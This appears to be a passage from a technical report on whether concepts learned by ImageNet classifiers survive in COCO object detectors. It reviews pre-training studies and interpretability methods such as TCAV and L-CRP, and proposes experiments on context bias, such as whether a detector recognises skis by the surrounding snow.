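|---|---|---|
| 35,000 | 36.3 | 36.3 |
| 10,000 | 25.9 | 26.0 |
| 3,500 | 9.3 | 16.0 |
| 1,000 | 3.5 | 9.9 |

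On COCO, detectors that start from ImageNet weights and from random weights perform equally well even with 10,000 training images, less than a tenth of the full set. ImageNet pre-training makes a large difference only with fewer images than that. It also helped on PASCAL VOC, where the pre-trained detector scored 82.7 and the randomly initialized one 77.6. VOC has about 15,000 training images, but only 2.3 objects per image and 20 categories. He and colleagues suspect that having few objects and categories has a similar effect to having few images.

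*Rethinking Training from Scratch for Object Detection* (Li, Zhang and Zhang, 2021) found that COCO can also supply the pre-training. The study first trained a Mask R-CNN on small versions of the COCO images, then fine-tuned it on the usual large ones. With 12 passes through the data in each stage, the detector reached an AP of 40.0. A detector pre-trained on ImageNet reached 38.2 after 12 passes through COCO and 39.2 after 24. This doesn't show that COCO teaches better concepts, because the first stage on COCO trained the whole detector, whereas ImageNet supplies only the backbone. Randomly cropping the small images also seems to have helped.

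These experiments show that a detector doesn't need concepts from ImageNet to do well on COCO, because it can learn equally useful features from COCO's images, boxes and masks. The results for small training sets suggest that ImageNet provides useful features when the second dataset is too small to learn them from.

But these results don't show that the two detectors have the same concepts. AP measures whether the boxes are correct, regardless of how the network found them. One detector might recognise a bus by its wheels and another by its rows of windows, and both could draw the same box. A detector with an ImageNet start might also still have features for terriers, which wouldn't affect its score because COCO labels every dog as "dog".

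### Similar accuracy with different later layers

In *Understanding the Effects of Pre-Training for Object Detectors via Eigenspectrum*, Shinya, Simo-Serra and Suzuki (2019) examined the internals of detectors that were almost equally accurate. They trained Mask R-CNN with a ResNet50 backbone on COCO. One detector started from random weights and reached an AP of 39.0 after 270,000 steps. Two others started from ImageNet weights; one reached 38.9 after 90,000 steps and the other reached 40.3 after 270,000.

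The researchers estimated how many independent patterns of activation each layer uses. If two of a layer's three units always rise and fall together, for example, the layer has at most two independent patterns. The method works as follows:

1. Pass 5,000 training images through the detector and record the activations of all the layer's units at every position.
2. Calculate the average product of the activations for every pair of units. These averages form a matrix Σ.
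3. Find the eigenvalues of Σ. Each one measures how strongly the activations vary along one pattern, which is a fixed combination of units.
4. Divide the eigenvalues by the largest one and count those above 0.001. This count is the layer's *intrinsic dimensionality*.

The detectors' early layers ended up with similar dimensionalities whatever the starting weights, but their later layers did not. The two detectors that started from ImageNet weights had similar dimensionalities even though one had trained three times as long, so the starting weights are a more likely cause of the difference in the later layers than the length of training. But only one detector started from random weights, so the comparison can't show how much two such detectors would differ by chance.

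In the detectors pretrained on ImageNet, the dimensionality of some late layers fell sharply in the first 10,000 steps of training on COCO. Shinya and colleagues conclude that the network lost some of what it had learned from ImageNet. One reason they suggest is that a detector for 80 classes doesn't need features as rich as those learned for 1,000, which would be consistent with losing distinctions between dog breeds. They also suggest that the last layers are too coarse for placing boxes, in which case the loss would be due to the detection task rather than the smaller number of classes.

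In some layers close to the classifier's output, the ImageNet network used less than half of the available dimensions, and the unused ones stayed unused after fine-tuning on COCO. Fine-tuning thus removed some information but did not give the later layers the same structure as in a detector trained from scratch.

Dimensionality measures how many patterns a layer uses but not what they represent. Two layers with 500 dimensions each may represent different concepts, and a layer that loses dimensions may keep all the concepts on a researcher's list. The study shows that networks with equal accuracy can differ in internal structure, but it doesn't identify any concept that survived or disappeared.

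Li and colleagues trained an ImageNet classifier to detect objects in COCO, then fine-tuned both the resulting detector and the original classifier on about 2,000 pictures of 102 kinds of flower, which COCO doesn't label. The detector reached 91.4%, compared with 95.0% for the original classifier. Much of what is useful for telling flowers apart may have survived the COCO training, but the last round of fine-tuning could also have restored it.

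Pictures with similar features in the OpenImages detector usually had similar features in the classifier too, but the reverse was less often true. Detection training therefore seems to add distinctions as well as remove them.

### Following concepts from ImageNet to COCO

Several recent studies use sparse autoencoders to follow features through fine-tuning. *Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation* (2024) applies them to CLIP and to MaPLe, an adapted version of CLIP. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) describes a pirate ship that CLIP had mistaken for a schooner. Before fine-tuning, the most active feature was associated with schooners and the second most active with pirate ships. Fine-tuning reversed their order, but the schooner feature was still active. That study's fine-tuning method limits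 how far the representations can change, so ordinary fine-tuning might preserve less.

*Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares a language model's autoencoder features before and after the model learns to process images, using the cosine similarity between their old and new directions. Text features stayed closely aligned with the old directions in every layer. Image features had moved away from the old directions in the early layers but aligned with them in later ones. Random directions, included as a baseline, had a similarity near zero.

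None of these studies covers ImageNet-1k followed by COCO, and there seems to be no published study that tracks named concepts through that change. The following experiment would do so:

1. Train three ResNet50 classifiers on ImageNet-1k, each from different random weights.
2. Turn each classifier into a detector and train it on COCO. Let all layers change, because engineers often freeze the first few, and frozen layers would keep their ImageNet concepts automatically.
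3. Train three detectors with the same architecture on COCO from random weights, until they reach a similar AP.
4. As a control, train each classifier on ImageNet for just as many extra steps, to see how much concepts move when neither the data nor the task changes.
5. As a second control, turn each classifier into a detector and train it on ImageNet pictures with boxes, to see which changes come from the task.
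6. Save copies of every network during training, including several from the first 10,000 steps on COCO, and look for the same concepts in all of them.

*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) shows that features change more in fine-tuning if the new output layers start untrained than if they are first trained alone for a while. In one experiment, the features changed much more when full fine-tuning began at once than when it followed 32 passes that trained only the new layers. A study should therefore keep the length of this preparation the same for all the fine-tuned networks, or vary it deliberately.

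For each concept, researchers would fit a concept vector in the original classifier and apply it unchanged to the fine-tuned detector. They would also fit a new vector in the detector. Suppose the original vector for terriers outlines them with an IoU of 0.40 in the classifier and 0.10 in the detector, but a new vector reaches 0.38. The detector still represents terriers, although with different units or different weights. Comparing these results with the detectors trained from random weights would distinguish the main cases:

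| Original vector in the fine-tuned detector | New vector in the fine-tuned detector | Detectors with a random start | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| works | works | have the concept | kept, and COCO teaches it too |
| works | works | lack the concept | left over from ImageNet |
| fails | works | have the concept | moved to other units, or learned again from COCO |
| fails | works | lack the concept | left over from ImageNet, but in other units |
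| fails | fails | lack the concept | lost during training on COCO |

The list of concepts should include some that only ImageNet-1k labels, such as terriers and car wheels, and some that COCO is more likely to teach, such as distant cars. If the terrier concept disappeared during training on COCO but survived detection training on ImageNet pictures, the change of dataset would be the more likely cause, though COCO's coarser labels could matter as much as its photographs. If it disappeared in both cases, the task would be the more likely cause. If detectors trained from random initialization also had most of the concepts on the list, that would support the view that networks converge.

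## Using findings from classifiers on detectors

A researcher who has studied the concepts in an ImageNet classifier may want to reuse four things on a COCO detector: the method of analysis, the images that define a concept, the concept vector, and a conclusion such as "this class depends on that background". The method needs a few changes because a detector makes many predictions for each image. The concept images work with any network, but a concept vector is specific to one layer of one network. A conclusion is also specific to one network, so the researcher has to test it again on the detector.

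### Concept importance for each box

TCAV measures how a class score would change if a layer's activations moved in the direction of a concept. A classifier has one "person" score per picture, while a detector has one for every box. Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Stability of Semantic Concept Representations in CNNs for Robust Explainability*, adapted TCAV to detectors, along with ICE, a method that finds recurring patterns in a layer without labels. The adapted analysis works as follows:

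1. Fit the concept vector exactly as in a classifier.
2. Choose one box and calculate the gradient of that box's class score. Its dot product with the concept vector shows whether more of the concept would raise the score.
3. To measure the importance of a pattern found by ICE, change the pattern slightly and record the effect on each box's class score. The original method records the effect on the whole picture's score.
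4. If the detector missed an object, mark where the object is and look through the boxes that the detector discarded. Choose the one with the highest IoU with the marked area and start the gradient from its class score.

Step 4 is possible because a detector first produces boxes across the whole image. Post-processing then removes boxes that have low scores or overlap a better box. If a detector misses a pedestrian, there is usually a raw box near that person with a low "person" score. The gradient of that score shows whether a stronger "legs" concept would have raised it.

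Separate results for each box matter in crowded scenes because an average can hide a concept's effect. If more "legs" would raise the score of a pedestrian's box by 0.4 and lower the score of a half-hidden cyclist's box by 0.4, the average effect would be zero, although the concept affects both. But the gradients are computed from class scores, so they show how a concept affects a box's label but not where the detector draws the box.

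### How stable concept vectors are

Fitting a concept vector twice can give two different vectors, because the result depends on the random starting weights and on the choice of examples. Mikriukov and colleagues therefore fit each vector 15 times and calculate a stability score:

stability = separability × consistency

Separability measures how well the vector distinguishes images of the concept from images of the study's other concepts. It is the average F1 score, which combines the share of the concept's images that are detected with the share of detections that are correct. Consistency is the average cosine similarity between vectors from different runs.

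Suppose that three runs for "legs" have F1 scores of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.85, and that the cosine similarities between their vectors are 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5. Separability is then 0.90, consistency is 0.60, and stability is 0.54. Each vector recognises legs well, but their directions differ considerably, so a researcher shouldn't draw strong conclusions from any one of them.

The study compares three shapes of concept vector. One has a weight for each unit and applies to activations averaged over the picture. Another has a weight for each position and applies to activations averaged over units. The largest, TCAV's original form, has a weight for every unit at every position. The table shows their stability in each network's best layer.

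| Network | Task and training set | Weight per unit | Weight per position | Weight per unit and position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5s | detection, COCO | 0.915 | 0.399 | 0.626 |
| SSD | detection, COCO | 0.909 | 0.567 | 0.712 |
| Faster R-CNN | detection, COCO | 0.882 | 0.548 | 0.647 |
| ResNet50 | classification, ImageNet-1k | 0.900 | 0.581 | 0.689 |
| EfficientNet | classification, ImageNet-1k | 0.885 | 0.513 | 0.816 |
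| SqueezeNet | classification, ImageNet-1k | 0.876 | 0.474 | 0.752 |

One weight per unit gave the most stable vectors in all six networks. Vectors with a weight per position were often consistent but separated the concepts badly, which fits the idea that networks represent concepts with combinations of units. The largest vectors separated concepts well but varied more between runs, perhaps because they have many weights to fit from few examples.

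The best scores for detectors and classifiers are close, but they come from different concepts. Mikriukov and colleagues tested the detectors with heads, torsos and legs cut out of COCO pictures and pasted onto random noise, and the classifiers with stripes, zigzags and dots from Broden. Stripes may be easier or harder to represent than legs, so the scores don't show that the two kinds of network are equally stable. A fair comparison would use the same concept images for all six networks.

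The choice of layer made a large difference. With one weight per unit, stability in YOLOv5s rose from 0.732 in the first of ten tested layers to 0.915 in the sixth, which was the best. The best layer was also the sixth of ten in SSD, but it was the ninth in Faster R-CNN and the fifth of seven in ResNet50. The layer that works well in a classifier is therefore only a rough guide to which layer will work well in a detector.

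Using more examples also helped. Mikriukov and colleagues fitted vectors to 20, 40, 60 and 80 images per concept and found little improvement beyond 40 or 60 in most cases. They recommend at least 60 for high stability. They also list network size among the factors they studied, but the six networks all have different architectures, so the results can't separate the effect of size from that of architecture.

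The gradients can also be unstable. In ResNet50 and YOLOv5s, averaging the gradients over 50 slightly noisy copies of each picture left the direction of the effect, positive or negative, unchanged in at least 90% of cases in every layer. The size of the effect was less reliable. In ResNet50 it changed by 20% to 31% in the first layer and by less than 1% in the last, whereas in YOLOv5s it still changed by about 14% in the last tested layer. TCAV's usual score counts only the direction, so it should be fairly safe to use in detectors, but claims about how much a concept matters need more care.

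### Why images carry over and vectors do not

*FastCAV* (2025), which presents a faster way to calculate concept vectors, splits a network into g, the part up to the chosen layer, and h, the rest, so the output for image x is h(g(x)). A set of images defines the concept, independently of the network's task or training data. The concept vector, however, is a direction in the space of activations g(x), and another network has a different g.

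A concept vector from a classifier often differs in length from one from a detector. A vector for a layer with 2,048 units has 2,048 weights, so it can't be used on a layer with 512. Even when the lengths match, the units don't correspond. Suppose that wheels activate the first of two units in a classifier and the second of two units in a detector. The concept vector is (1, 0) in the classifier and (0, 1) in the detector. Their cosine similarity is zero, although both networks represent wheels, and the classifier's vector would match whatever activates the detector's first unit. A detector fine-tuned from that classifier is a partial exception, because its units start out the same as the classifier's.

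Researchers can thus collect pictures of wheels once and fit a new vector in each network. Mikriukov and colleagues, for example, used YOLOv5s to find image patches for heads, torsos and legs, checked them by eye, and used them for the other two detectors as well.

Reused images can also carry a bias from one study to the next, because concept vectors often depend on the backgrounds in those images. Schwalbe and colleagues measured this dependence in five classifiers and two detectors, YOLOv5s and DETR. They pasted cut-out objects onto different kinds of scene and measured how well existing concept vectors outlined them. With Net2Vec vectors fitted to PASCAL VOC images, the IoU for cats was 8.4% higher indoors than on a random mix of backgrounds, while the IoU for cows was 19.1% lower. These figures are averages over all seven networks, so they don't show whether backgrounds affect detectors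 more or less than classifiers.

The bias against cows indoors may come from the concept images or from the network. To find out which, Schwalbe and colleagues suggest refitting the vector to objects on random backgrounds. If the bias disappears, it came from the concept images. If it remains, the network itself may represent cows less well indoors. Anyone who reuses concept images from a classifier study should therefore vary the backgrounds first.

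### What detectors use besides the object

Most of the methods for explaining detectors that *Explaining What Machines See* covers produce heatmaps, which mark the pixels that contributed to an answer. For a detected bus, the heatmap often just covers the bus. *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations* (Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues, 2022) introduces L-CRP, which also shows which units contributed and what each one responded to in the picture.

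L-CRP starts with the class score of one box and distributes it backwards through the network as *relevance*. Each unit passes its relevance to the units before it in proportion to what they contributed:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · Rⱼ

Here Rⱼ is the relevance of unit j, zᵢⱼ is the contribution of unit i to unit j, and zⱼ is the sum of all contributions to unit j. If a unit with a relevance of 8 received contributions of 3 and 1, it passes back 6 and 2. To see what a single unit responded to, the method blocks the relevance of all other units in that layer and traces the remaining relevance back to the pixels. The result is a heatmap for one unit and one detection.

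A unit's *context score* for a class is the share of its positive relevance that falls outside the object, averaged over several pictures. If 70 of 100 points of relevance fall outside a frisbee's box, the score for that picture is 0.7. Dreyer and colleagues calculated these scores for two detectors and two segmentation networks, which assign a class to every pixel. They covered the backgrounds with noise or plain colours and measured how much each unit's relevance changed. If the scores are accurate, the relevance of high-scoring units should change most.

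| Network | Training images | Correlation, L-CRP | Correlation, activation maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNet | Cityscapes (street scenes) | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| DeepLabV3+ | PASCAL VOC | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| YOLOv5 | COCO | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| YOLOv6 | COCO | 0.71 | 0.66 |

L-CRP's scores predict the changes reasonably well in the COCO detectors and less well in the network for street scenes. Scores from activation maps correlate with the changes almost as well, but they overestimate how much context the networks use because a unit can also respond to objects outside the box under study. A unit for giraffe skin, for example, is active on every giraffe in a picture. The root-mean-square difference between the scores and the measured changes is 0.40 for activation maps and 0.17 for L-CRP.

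The context score also depends on the class. One unit in YOLOv6 responds to a wavy texture, which is part of the object on a bird's feathers but part of the background in the water around a boat. So a finding that a unit "responds to background" holds only for particular classes. When objects are marked with bounding boxes, the score will also miss some context, because the corners of a box usually contain background that counts as part of the object.

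Dreyer and colleagues then tested whether context affects YOLOv6's detections. Units for dogs contributed to frisbee detections, and when they painted the dog out of one picture, the detector no longer found the frisbee. Switching off the dog units lowered the raw "frisbee" score by about 6% in pictures with a dog and had no significant effect in pictures without one. The effect is small on average, but it can change the result when the detector's confidence is already borderline.

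Dreyer and colleagues found a similar link between surfboards and people. Switching off person units lowered the "surfboard" score more than switching off surfboard units lowered the "person" score. In some pictures, switching off three of the layer's 512 units made the detector miss the surfboard. The experiments used one layer of one detector, and the researchers chose the examples after looking for context, so the results show that such dependence exists but not how common it is.

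Motzkus, Mikriukov and colleagues (2024), in *Locally Testing Model Detections for Semantic Global Concepts*, start from a named concept instead of a single unit. They fit a concept vector, distribute a detection's score backwards as in L-CRP, and keep only the relevance along that vector. This shows whether a detection used "wheel", for example, even if the network represents wheels across many units. They apply the method to SSD and Faster R-CNN, both trained on COCO, and reuse concept images from Broden that weren't part of the detectors' training.

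Their maps for "person" detections show positive contributions from surfboards, skis and stop signs. They don't report how large these contributions are, and they didn't remove the objects to see whether the detector still found the person. Experiments by Dreyer and colleagues suggest that surfboards have a fairly weak effect on person detection, at least in YOLOv6.

Motzkus and colleagues also found that a concept vector may cover only part of its concept. When they sorted pictures by how much a detection used "wheel", pictures with similar values showed wheels of similar size and orientation on similar vehicles. A low value may therefore mean that the vector doesn't fit the kind of wheel in the picture, even if the detector uses that wheel.

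### Co-occurrence in the dataset or the detection task

The surfboard result is some of the better evidence that dependence on context comes from the training images. In COCO's training data, 97% of surfboards appear with a person, but only 5% of people appear with a surfboard. People are therefore more useful for detecting surfboards than surfboards are for detecting people, and the detector's dependence follows the same pattern. The task, architecture and training images are the same in both directions, so none of them can explain the difference by itself.

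Other differences between the two classes could still contribute. COCO has many more examples of people than of surfboards, and surfboards are often partly hidden. Object size may also matter. For *Hard ImageNet*, Moayeri, Singla and Feizi (2022) selected 15 ImageNet classes with strong misleading cues in their surroundings. They found that the objects in these classes were smaller and less centred than those in a comparison set, and they think this makes classifiers depend more on the surroundings. If the same is true of detectors, COCO's many small objects could increase their use of context regardless of which objects appear together.

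*Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) tested ImageNet classifiers on real photographs that show a misleading cue for an object but not the object itself. All the models trained only on ImageNet-1k depended heavily on such cues, including cues that the researchers had found with a different model. The researchers concluded that the main problem is the training set rather than the particular classifier. Pre-training on the larger ImageNet-21k reduced this dependence on average, but it remained strong for several classes. The study tested only classifiers, so it doesn't show whether a detector trained on the same pictures would use the cues less.

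The position of a detector's box might depend less on context than its class label does, because a dog in the image helps little in placing the box around a frisbee. The L-CRP experiments explain only the class scores, so they don't test this.

Two changes to the training would help separate these causes. One is to train a YOLOv6 detector on COCO after replacing each picture that shows both a dog and a frisbee with one that shows a frisbee but no dog. If painting out dogs no longer affected frisbee detections in the remaining test pictures, the co-occurrence would be the cause. The other is to train a classifier with the same backbone on the same COCO pictures to predict which categories are present. If that classifier depended on dogs much more than the detector does, the task would matter too.

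### Testing a claim about skis and snow

Many claims about ImageNet classifiers have no direct counterpart in COCO. *Salient ImageNet* (Singla and Feizi, 2021) found that a ResNet50's accuracy on "plate" fell by about 32 percentage points when noise was added to the food, but COCO detectors have no "plate" category. Skis are a better test case because "ski" is one of the 15 classes in *Hard ImageNet* and COCO labels skis with masks.

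Suppose that an ImageNet classifier seems to recognise skis partly by the snow around them. A researcher could test whether a COCO detector does the same in these steps:

1. **Measure the effect in the classifier.** Compare its "ski" scores for skis on snow, skis elsewhere, and snow without skis. For the last group, the researcher can paint the skis out, as *Corner Cases* (2025) does to find ImageNet classes that a classifier still predicts when the object is gone.
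2. **Collect concept images for snow.** Use at least 60, and include snow without skis and skis without snow. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) points out that researchers usually fit each concept vector without regard to related concepts, so a "snow" vector from ski pictures alone might also respond to skis.
3. **Fit a new snow vector in the detector.** Test several layers, repeat the fitting about 15 times, and choose a layer where the vector is stable.
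4. **Calculate the effect of snow on each "skis" box.** For missed skis, use the best-matching box from before post-processing.
5. **Change the background.** Cut out the skis and the skier, and paste them at the same size and position onto other snowy scenes and onto scenes without snow.
6. **Erase snow inside the detector.** Remove the snow direction from the layer's activations and check whether the "skis" scores fall.
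7. **Show the detector snow without skis.** Count how often it reports skis that aren't there.

Step 5 needs careful image editing. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) describes a procedure for swapping the backgrounds of dog pictures, which would also work for skis. Each new background comes from another dog photograph, with the dog and a five-pixel margin around it removed. A detector then checks the result for remains of the dog or a newly generated animal. The procedure also softens the edges of the pasted dog so that the network can't use a hard outline as a clue. For skis, the check should also cover poles, boots and ski tracks.

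The second set of snowy scenes shows how much the editing itself hurts detection. Suppose the detector finds the skis in 160 of 200 original pictures, in 150 when the snow is replaced with different snow, and in 100 when it is replaced with grass or sand. The editing then accounts for a loss of 10 and the missing snow for a loss of 50. If the detector instead found the skis in 148 of the pictures with grass or sand, the snow would hardly matter.

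For step 6, if a holds the activations at one position and v is the snow vector scaled to length 1, the new activations are

a′ = a − (a · v) v

After erasure, the activations contain nothing in the direction of v and are otherwise as close to the original ones as possible. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) uses this kind of erasure and calls a concept necessary if erasing it changes the output. Any change to the activations might disturb a detector, so the researcher should also erase random directions and check the scores of unrelated boxes, such as those for cars.

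The main outcomes would be:

| Skis without snow in the background | Snow erased from the activations | What follows for the claim |
|---|---|---|
| detector finds clearly fewer | "skis" scores fall, other scores hardly change | confirmed for this detector |
| detector finds clearly fewer | no more effect than a random direction | the background matters, but snow may not be the reason |
| detector finds about as many | no more effect than a random direction | refuted for this detector, if the classifier fails on the same pictures |
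| detector finds about as many | "skis" scores fall slightly | the detector uses snow but doesn't need it |
| detector finds clearly fewer | scores for all classes fall | the erasure is too crude to identify the cause |

The condition in the third row is needed because the classifier may also do well on the edited pictures. In that case, either the claim about the classifier was wrong or the pictures are too easy, and the detector's result is not evidence about transfer. The researcher should also decide before the test how large a loss counts as "clearly fewer".

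If the background matters but snow doesn't, the detector may be using other things that are common on ski slopes. *SpurLens* (2025), a study of misleading cues in language models that accept images, lists trees, goggles, helmets and chairlifts as possible cues for skis. People are another possible cue, because most skis in photographs are on someone's feet. Step 5 keeps the skier, so testing whether the detector relies on people would require a separate set of pictures without the skier.

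Step 7 tests a different kind of error. A detector might miss skis on grass without reporting skis on an empty slope, because it needs both the object and the snow. A classifier that must assign one of 1,000 classes is more likely to label an empty slope "ski", since it has no "nothing" class. The researcher should therefore compare how much higher each network's ski score is on empty slopes than on empty scenes without snow, instead of only counting wrong answers.

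Even when a finding from classifiers also holds for a detector, ImageNet training may not be the cause. Skis probably appear on snow in both datasets, so a detector could learn to associate the two from COCO alone. Repeating the test on detectors trained on COCO from random starting weights would show whether COCO is enough to produce the association.
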